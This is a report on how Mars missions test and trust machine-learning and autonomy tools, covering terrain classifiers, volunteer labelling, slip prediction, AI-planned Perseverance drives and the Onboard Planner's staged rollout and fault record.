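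The team tested NOAH-H on four HiRISE images of Jezero crater without further training. It classified most of the terrain well, including large ripples that run in a different direction from those at Oxia Planum. But some ripples at Jezero have smaller ones crossing their crests in a herringbone pattern, which the training images lacked. NOAH-H often labelled these crests as rugged bedrock, so a planner would expect solid rock where there was a ridge of loose material. It also mistook very small ripples for smooth ground, a less serious error because both classes are loose material.

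Before Perseverance landed, 63 people from the Mars 2020 science team mapped Jezero by hand, finishing in April 2020. This gave the NOAH-H team a good map to compare with its own. The two maps agreed closely on the large ripples and broadly on most other features. To compare them, the team had to merge three of the hand-drawn map's categories into one, treat boulder fields as a stand-in for slopes of fallen rock, and assume that any area without a surface category was bedrock. These choices are reasonable, but the agreement partly depends on them.

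Where available, pictures from Perseverance and its helicopter, Ingenuity, supported the individual classes. They confirm that the ground looks like its label, but they do not show how much a wheel would slip on it.

NOAH-H also often gave the same ground different classes where HiRISE images overlapped. To resolve these conflicts, the team gave each class up to 14 points for how reliably NOAH-H identified it and up to 7 for how hazardous it was, then kept the class with the higher total. Reliability therefore counted for more than hazard, and the team would choose a harmless class with 12 points for reliability and 1 for hazard over a hazardous one with 3 and 7. A map made only for safety could keep the more hazardous class in every conflict, but rovers would have to take longer detours.

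Nobody can yet test the map of Oxia Planum by driving, because no rover has been there. The map is a planned input to route planning for the Rosalind Franklin rover, which has not launched.

### Checking volunteers' labels against experts'

A classifier for images taken on the ground needs far more labels than rover drivers have time to make. For its AI4Mars project, JPL asked volunteers on the Zooniverse website to outline four kinds of terrain: soil, bedrock, sand and big rocks. They produced about 326,000 labelled versions of 35,000 images from Curiosity, Opportunity and Spirit. Around ten people labelled each image. JPL told the volunteers on Zooniverse that it was using their labels to train new versions of SPOC.

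Volunteers often disagreed, so Swan and colleagues merged their labels pixel by pixel. A pixel got a class only if at least three people, and more than 65 per cent of those who labelled it, chose that class. If six people chose soil, one sand and one bedrock, the pixel became soil, with 75 per cent agreement. If three chose soil, two sand and one bedrock, the pixel stayed blank because agreement was only 50 per cent.

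The team trained one network on the merged labels and another on the labels of one randomly chosen volunteer per image. It tested both on a separate set of images, each labelled by three experts drawn from rover drivers and mission scientists. The table shows how the two networks did on pixels that all three experts had labelled the same way.

| True class | Right, one volunteer's labels | Right, merged labels | Main error with merged labels |
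|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | 96.0% | 99.1% | Sand (0.6%) |
| Bedrock | 90.9% | 94.9% | Soil (3.6%) |
| Sand | 96.5% | 93.5% | Bedrock (5.6%) |
| Big rock | 82.8% | 93.2% | Soil (6.8%) |
| All pixels | 95.0% | 96.7% | |

Merging raised the overall accuracy, but it also raised the share of sand that the network mistook for bedrock, the most dangerous error, from 3.2 to 5.6 per cent. Missing a big rock is less serious because the rover's stereo cameras can detect it by its shape, whereas they cannot tell flat sand from flat rock. Swan and colleagues call the benefit of merging inconclusive, so the differences between the two networks may not mean much, but overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety here either way.

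These scores also come from the clearest cases. The experts labelled only what they were confident about, and the test set excluded every pixel that they disagreed on or that only one or two had labelled. Such pixels were more common for bedrock and big rocks, which suggests even experts find those two classes ambiguous.

The volunteers' labels contain some obvious mistakes. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Mars Imagery Classification and Segmentation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows rocks labelled as sand and a patch of sand labelled as bedrock. The paper also divides Curiosity's images by date, using the first 1,486 sols for training and later ones for testing. It reports that soil fell from 45 to 26 per cent of the labelled area between the two periods, while sand rose from 10 to 16 per cent. The expert test set spans the terrain types along Curiosity's route, so it does not show how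 well a network trained on the early sols would have classified the sandier ground that came later.

### Predictions tested against measured slip

An expert can judge that a patch looks like sand, but a rover has to drive over it to measure how far its wheels slip. *Mars Traversability Prediction* (2025) calls reliable labels of this kind infeasible on Mars, because there is no ground truth and collecting data costs too much. A year later, Chiu and colleagues obtained them from Perseverance's driving records, which cover about 500 sols, 45 kilometres and 43,000 images.

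They worked out where the wheels later went in each image, and attached the measured slip to those pixels. A network already trained on other images turned the pixels into lists of numbers, and a smaller one learned to order them from low slip to high. During training it also used the rover's tilt, acceleration and suspension angles. For each pixel, the system then predicts three values: *q*₅₀, the median slip, and *q*₁₀ and *q*₉₀, between which the slip should fall 80 per cent of the time. The risk score is

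$$r=\max(q_{90}-q_{10},\;q_{50})$$

Ground gets a high score if the predicted slip is high or the prediction is uncertain. For example, if the median predicted slip is 0.10 but the range runs from 0.05 to 0.45, the score is 0.40, the width of the range.

On 35 sols kept out of training, the system scored a hazardous pixel higher than a safe one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the best older method. With a fixed cut-off, 84 per cent of its hazard detections were right, but it missed about three in ten hazardous pixels. When the team left out the rover's other sensors during training, the rank correlation between predicted and measured slip fell from 0.72 to 0.32.

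This is the most direct published test of terrain predictions against driving on Mars, but it has little data on the most dangerous ground. Perseverance rarely slipped badly, because its drivers and software kept it off such ground. "Hazardous" here mostly means the worst tenth of the slip that the rover did experience, plus rocks that stick up. For the rocks and ripples the rover avoided, the system learned only that the drivers or software had decided against driving there. Nobody knows how many of those places would have trapped the rover. The test sols also come from many points along the route, so predicting their terrain is easier than predicting terrain beyond the route's end.

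Chiu and colleagues tested the system on a rover on Earth, connected to a copy of Perseverance's navigation software, but it has not run on Mars. The network ran on a separate computer because the one on the rover was too slow. The rover steered around boulders on mostly flat ground. This shows that the network and the navigation software work together, but ordinary stereo vision can find boulders too. The main reason for adding the network is to avoid slippery ground that looks safe by its shape, and the trial did not test this.

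### Two drives planned by a generative AI model

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by Claude, a general-purpose AI model that accepts both images and text. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first drives on another world planned by an AI. Claude chose the waypoints, the fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally choose them, and usually place them no more than 100 metres apart.

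JPL gave the model HiRISE images and slope data from elevation maps. Anthropic, the model's developer, reports in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that the engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, built a path from ten-metre segments, then reviewed and revised its waypoints. It wrote the revised path in Rover Markup Language, which JPL uses for rover commands.

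JPL and Anthropic disagree about which images the model had. JPL says it used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. Anthropic says it did not have images from the rover's own cameras, and the later corrections support this. When engineers reviewed the plans, they could see sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly in the ground-level images, and they divided the route there more finely than the model had. Anthropic calls this and the other changes minor.

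Before sending the commands, the engineers also ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software, and Anthropic adds that the simulation predicted hazards along the route. People made the only correction that either account describes, after looking at better images.

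Perseverance drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres on December 10 (sol 1,709). The model planned only part of the second drive, which took two and a half hours. According to the caption to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, human drivers planned the first part using the rover's images of the ground ahead. After that, the rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, could choose its own path, but only inside boxes called "keep-in zones". The map shows the planned and driven routes as separate lines, but NASA does not say how far apart they were.

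The two drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a usable route from orbital images, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often it would make a dangerous mistake. A method that failed on one drive in four would still complete both drives 56 per cent of the time, and here the reviewers and AutoNav could have corrected some errors. Neither account gives the model's accuracy for each terrain class, as developers do for SPOC or NOAH-H. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but it gives no measured times and has a commercial interest in the result.

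No third drive of this kind seems to have been announced. In August, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described AI route preparation as something NASA was still testing. In October, *Perseverance Mars Rover Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (Cowing, 2026) reproduced a NASA announcement in which "rover planners on Earth" select the waypoints. According to the announcement, AutoNav assessed the terrain for more than 90 per cent of the rover's 45.2 kilometres. The two December drives make up about 1 per cent of that distance.

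## How mission teams test and approve automation before relying on it

Before Perseverance drove the two AI-planned routes, engineers reviewed the plans and ran the commands through a simulated rover. Few mission teams have published how they decide that such checks are enough. The fullest account is of the Onboard Planner, another program, which has scheduled Perseverance's activities since October 2023. Its developers describe the whole process from first tests to daily use, though the planner doesn't classify images or use machine learning. Teams using machine learning have mostly general guidance, and the most detailed guidance is European.

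### What a team needs to know first

A team has to ask how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether a simpler check could catch it, and who could switch the program off. The answers differ widely between systems.

| System | Cost of a mistake | Can people undo it? | Simpler check | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive tags | A user misses an image | Yes, the image is still there | Look at a sample of tags | Remove the tags |
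| Deletion of cloudy images in orbit | A clear image is lost | No | Look at a sample of rejects before deletion | Send a command at the next radio contact |
| AEGIS | A few minutes and some power | Partly, by measuring another rock later | Onboard safety checks | Leave it out of the next plan |
| Terrain map for driving | At worst, a stuck rover | Perhaps not | Look at the rover's own images | Plan the route without it |
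| Onboard Planner | Lost activities; at worst, a drained battery or damaged motor | Often, by repeating the activity | Onboard fault protection | Go back to a fixed schedule |

Operators on Earth can switch off automation only when they are in contact with the spacecraft, so anything that could cause serious harm between contacts needs a safeguard on board.

Teams also have to decide whether they need AI. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises US space programmes, distinguishes three situations in its comments to the US standards agency NIST. AI may be the only way to meet a need, it may improve on something that already works, or it may already be in use, so that operators have to establish trust afterwards. The Onboard Planner improved on a working method, so its team could compare the two and return to the earlier method. Archive tags had no such alternative, because nobody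 could search millions of images by eye.

### The trusted-AI framework and its trial at JPL

The Aerospace Corporation developed a Framework for Trusted AI to help teams make these decisions. The framework defines trusted AI as AI that gives reasonable confidence that it has properly met its users' objectives. Since "trust" is too vague to test, the framework breaks it into attributes that a team can measure. The importance of each attribute, if it matters at all, depends on the use and on how independently the system acts.

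*Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework* (Mandrake, Doran and colleagues, 2022) describes two projects on which JPL tried the framework. MAARS is a set of programs meant to run on a rover and make it safer and more productive. OWLS combines instruments and software to search for life on an icy moon. Its software would summarise the measurements and decide which to send to Earth first, so a mistake could prevent the most important evidence from being sent.

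The team also interviewed JPL staff who build autonomous systems about what they would need to trust one. Mandrake and colleagues write that two difficulties have held back AI in such systems: ensuring that the algorithms will perform as intended, and ensuring that users will understand and trust how they work. A good test score addresses the algorithms' performance but not users' understanding and trust.

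*Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy* (Amini, Ono and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trial led to considerable changes in the framework. The version for space missions estimates how much trust a project needs based on how critical the mission is and who has a stake in it. A flight engineer worried about losing the spacecraft may need different evidence from a scientist worried about losing data.

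Both projects were still in development, so the trial could show whether the framework prompted useful questions but not whether systems approved with its help fail less often. The two organisations also wrote up the trial themselves.

### European guidance on machine learning

The most detailed public guidance is ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024). ECSS is a joint effort by the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry to write common standards for space projects. Its recommendations in the handbook are not binding. The handbook notes that neither ESA nor other space agencies had finished standards for qualifying AI, which left each project to set its own.

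The handbook uses the existing European software categories, which depend on the worst effect a failure could have and on whether an approved safeguard exists. The safeguard can be hardware, other software or an operating procedure.

| Worst effect of a failure | Category without a safeguard | Category with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
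| Major damage to the mission's results | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | D | D |

The handbook does not cover category A, so it gives no way to approve a learned program that would be the only protection against a catastrophe. A software safeguard has to meet the standard for the category above the learned program's, so adding one moves much of the work from the learned program to the safeguard.

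The ECSS handbook recommends that a team list the ways each component could fail, trace the effects through the spacecraft, and then build a "safety cage" around the learned program. The cage is a set of conventional checks that block or replace dangerous outputs. For example, a learned program might estimate a lander's height above the Moon so that the lander can fire its engines at the right time. If the engines fire too late, the lander crashes, while firing too early may only waste fuel. A conventional program would also estimate the height, and its estimate would count for more as the lander neared the ground. The handbook advises against using more machine learning as the safeguard.

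A safety cage is easier to build for a height estimate than for an image label. Physics limits how far a lander can fall in a second, but no simple formula can determine whether a patch of ground shows a crater. JPL's rule that deleted "spider" labels far from the south pole is one of the few such checks for an image classifier, and it worked only because spiders occur in a known region.

A team should first define the full range of conditions the program will meet, including the worst cases, and check that the training data cover it. The handbook recommends written labelling rules, close involvement of experts, and checks on labels from volunteers. It also suggests reviewing the data before choosing a type of model. According to the handbook, real data are rarely available before a mission, so teams often have to use simulated or laboratory images, and it is hard to tell how well these match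 the real ones. The flood detector trained on Sentinel-2 images failed because those images did not match the mission's own.

**Testing.** The test set should be used only once, on the final candidate, and should contain no artificially altered images. For datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples, the handbook mentions setting aside about 10 per cent for the test, which is too little for rare classes. With 3,000 images, the test set would include about three images of a class that makes up 1 per cent of the data. The handbook partly makes up for this by recommending separate tests on high-risk inputs and difficult conditions, such as poor light. It also recommends tests on inputs unlike the training data and on networks with some stored bits flipped, as radiation can do in space. If engineers compress a network to fit the flight computer, they should repeat the tests on that computer.

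**Monitoring.** The handbook recommends that operators record the program's inputs and outputs and compare the inputs with the test set. A camera that gradually darkens, for instance, can make a previously reliable network unreliable. The handbook also recommends keeping old versions and providing a secure way to send new ones. In what it calls shadow deployment, a new version runs alongside the old one but has no effect on the spacecraft until the team has compared their results. HYPSO-1's operators similarly ran their classifier for months while still choosing images in the usual way.

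The handbook generally recommends sending data to the ground and retraining models there rather than on board, except for fairly simple models. SpIRIT's team retrained its cloud detector on board because the satellite's radio link was too slow. The handbook's advice may be impractical for a satellite that small, even if it suits a large mission.

A binding standard may follow. In late 2025, ECSS (2025) listed a document on engineering and verifying machine-learning software as planned or in production. A project for the European Space Agency applies verification methods to three uses, including Earth observation and camera-based navigation, as a step towards extending the handbook.

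NASA does not seem to have published an equivalent handbook. It does have a Framework for the Ethical Use of AI, which *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* (2023) says should be expanded. However, an engineer cannot determine from general principles of that kind how many test images are enough.

### How Perseverance's planner works

Operators used to send a Mars rover a fixed timetable that set when it would work, heat its motors and sleep. They could not predict exactly how long an activity would take or how cold the rover would be, so they allowed plenty of spare time and energy. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports a study of Curiosity which found that activities took on average 28 per cent less time or energy than planned.

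With the Onboard Planner, operators instead send a list of activities with their priorities, allowed times, battery limits and dependencies on other activities. The planner takes the activities in order of priority and gives each one a time that satisfies these constraints. It never moves an activity it has already placed. This can miss the best schedule, but it saves computing time on a processor that runs at only 133 MHz. A second program starts activities earlier if the rover is idle, or later if, for example, a motor is still cold. If something runs far off schedule, the planner makes a new schedule.

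The planner is easier to test than an image classifier because its rules define what a correct schedule is, whereas somebody has to label every test image before a classifier can be tested. In one test of the planner, engineers made activity A fail. Activity C depended on A, so it had to come off the schedule. Two later activities still had to run, and they did.

### From simulation to control of the rover

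JPL began developing the planner and its ground software in 2016. They took control in stages, as EO-1's software had done two decades earlier.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| From October 2021 | Tests of the flight software, mostly in simulation |
| July and November 2022 | Tests on Perseverance's twin on Earth |
| May–July 2023 | Three trials on Mars |
| July 2023 | Training for more than 150 staff |
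| August 2023 | Full rehearsal with the mission team and the twin rover |
| October 5, 2023 | The planner takes over, but keeps activities in a fixed order |
| By May 2024 | It can also reorder activities and add optional ones |

The simulation tests covered 154 requirements and revealed 57 anomalies. The team resolved each anomaly by correcting the software or giving operators a rule to avoid the problem. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, which is complicated because the rover has to warm its motors before using them, sometimes while its main computer is asleep. Engineers also converted real plans from the rover's first 600 sols and ran them with the planner in control.

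The first trial on Mars lasted about half an hour and used only dummy activities that moved nothing. The team also practised switching the planner off (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). The second trial added sleep, heating and radio contacts, again with dummy activities. The planner did not run a whole sol of real work until the third trial. In the August rehearsal, the team fully met every objective except heating during the change from one plan to the next, which it met in part.

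Staff also practised moving between the old and new methods in both directions. The team did not want to use both indefinitely, because switching would confuse operators and make mistakes more likely, so it required the planner to handle every kind of work before taking over. For about the first six months, each planning shift included a specialist in the new system.

Some of the planner's features have never been used on Mars, including one that would have let activities expand and another that would have let operators state a preferred time. Waldram explains that their benefits did not justify the work of testing them and preparing operators. Hardware also limits how the planner can be used. Switching the heater on the sample-handling arm puts extra load on the arm, so operators sometimes have to keep the rover awake when the planner would let it sleep.

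### Faults and fallback in flight

Between October 2023 and March 2025, the mission team filed 159 incident reports, of which 25 concerned the new planning system. Six of these involved failed activities. Waldram splits cases that had more than one cause, and attributes 1.5 of the six to the planner's flight software, 3.5 to heating data and 1 to a ground process. In one software fault, the rover rejected an entire plan because it had arrived by an unusual radio route.

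Heating was therefore the main source of problems in flight, as it had been of critical anomalies in testing. The tests had identified this weakness but had not removed it. The problems in flight came largely from heating data that people prepared with new scripts and had to check by hand. A planner that follows its rules perfectly can still fail if its inputs are wrong, as can a classifier that perfectly learns the wrong labels.

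None of these faults made the team return to the old timetable. The team did return to it when the sun came between Earth and Mars in late 2023 and, according to Waldram, for a software update. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, lists only the first of these returns. By September 25, 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols.

This is a good record, but it cannot rule out rare faults. If the chance of a fault serious enough to force a return is *q* per plan, the chance of seeing none in 384 plans is

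$$(1-q)^{384}$$

If *q* is one in 128, that chance is still about 5 per cent. Perseverance runs roughly 200 plans a year, so the record is compatible with one or two such faults a year.

### What the planner has gained the mission

Before the planner took over, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023) forecast that the planner could cut the rover's energy use by up to 20 per cent and complete some science campaigns in 25 per cent fewer days. The later accounts by Waldram and Chien do not report a direct measurement of either. In the planner's first weeks of use, the rover discarded about a fifth of the energy it saved because its battery was full.

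Operators now use some of the spare energy for optional activities, which run only if the rover has enough time and power. An informal analysis of more than 300 sols found that 96 per cent of these activities succeeded, adding about 7.7 per cent to the planned activities. Many are atmospheric observations, so other kinds of science may not have increased by as much. The planner also saves whole sols that the rover would otherwise have spent recharging. Chien considers this more valuable but does not quantify it. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, October 2026) reported a significant fall in idle time.

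The project missed at least one of its original goals. The team had hoped to start using the planner 90 days after landing, but it didn't take over until more than two and a half years after landing. Another aim was to make five-hour daily planning possible on the ground, but planning took an average of 6.5 hours in early 2025.

### Developers as their own reviewers

All of these accounts come from people who built, tested or operated the planner. Chien calls the result "overwhelmingly successful". The team has been open about faults, but it also chose what to measure and publish. An outside reviewer might have compared similar sols under the old and new methods, or asked the team to measure the forecast savings.

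Most of the evidence on image classifiers has the same problem. The teams that trained HiRISENet, MSLNet and the crater classifier also reported the classifiers' scores, and a team has little reason to publish a paper about a system it stopped using. Published results could therefore make classifiers look more reliable than they are.

Developers publish some failures, as the teams behind MERNet and the flood detector did. HYPSO-1 is the clearest case of a team deciding against relying on a classifier. But the flood detector's team had repaired its network before publishing, and HYPSO-1's operators had not yet let their classifier choose images. Failures that teams could not repair, or discovered only after relying on a classifier, are more likely to be missing from the literature.

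Some plans are also no longer mentioned publicly, with no published explanation, such as JPL's plans for TextureCam on Curiosity and for onboard software on Mars Odyssey. They may have been dropped because of money or computer memory, but outsiders can't tell whether accuracy played a part.

Independent evidence is scarce. Even when the suspected craters were checked with HiRISE, the classifier's developers chose the sites and reported the results. In their critical review, Wang and colleagues question what earlier studies prove, but the review is not an inspection of a mission's records. There seems to be no published independent audit of an image classifier in use on a space mission, and no public register of such classifiers' errors.

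Perseverance's 159 incident reports show that missions already collect some of this information internally. To be useful for classifiers, a public register would also need to record how many images each classifier processed and how many of its labels people checked. Otherwise, a classifier that nobody checked would appear to have no errors.
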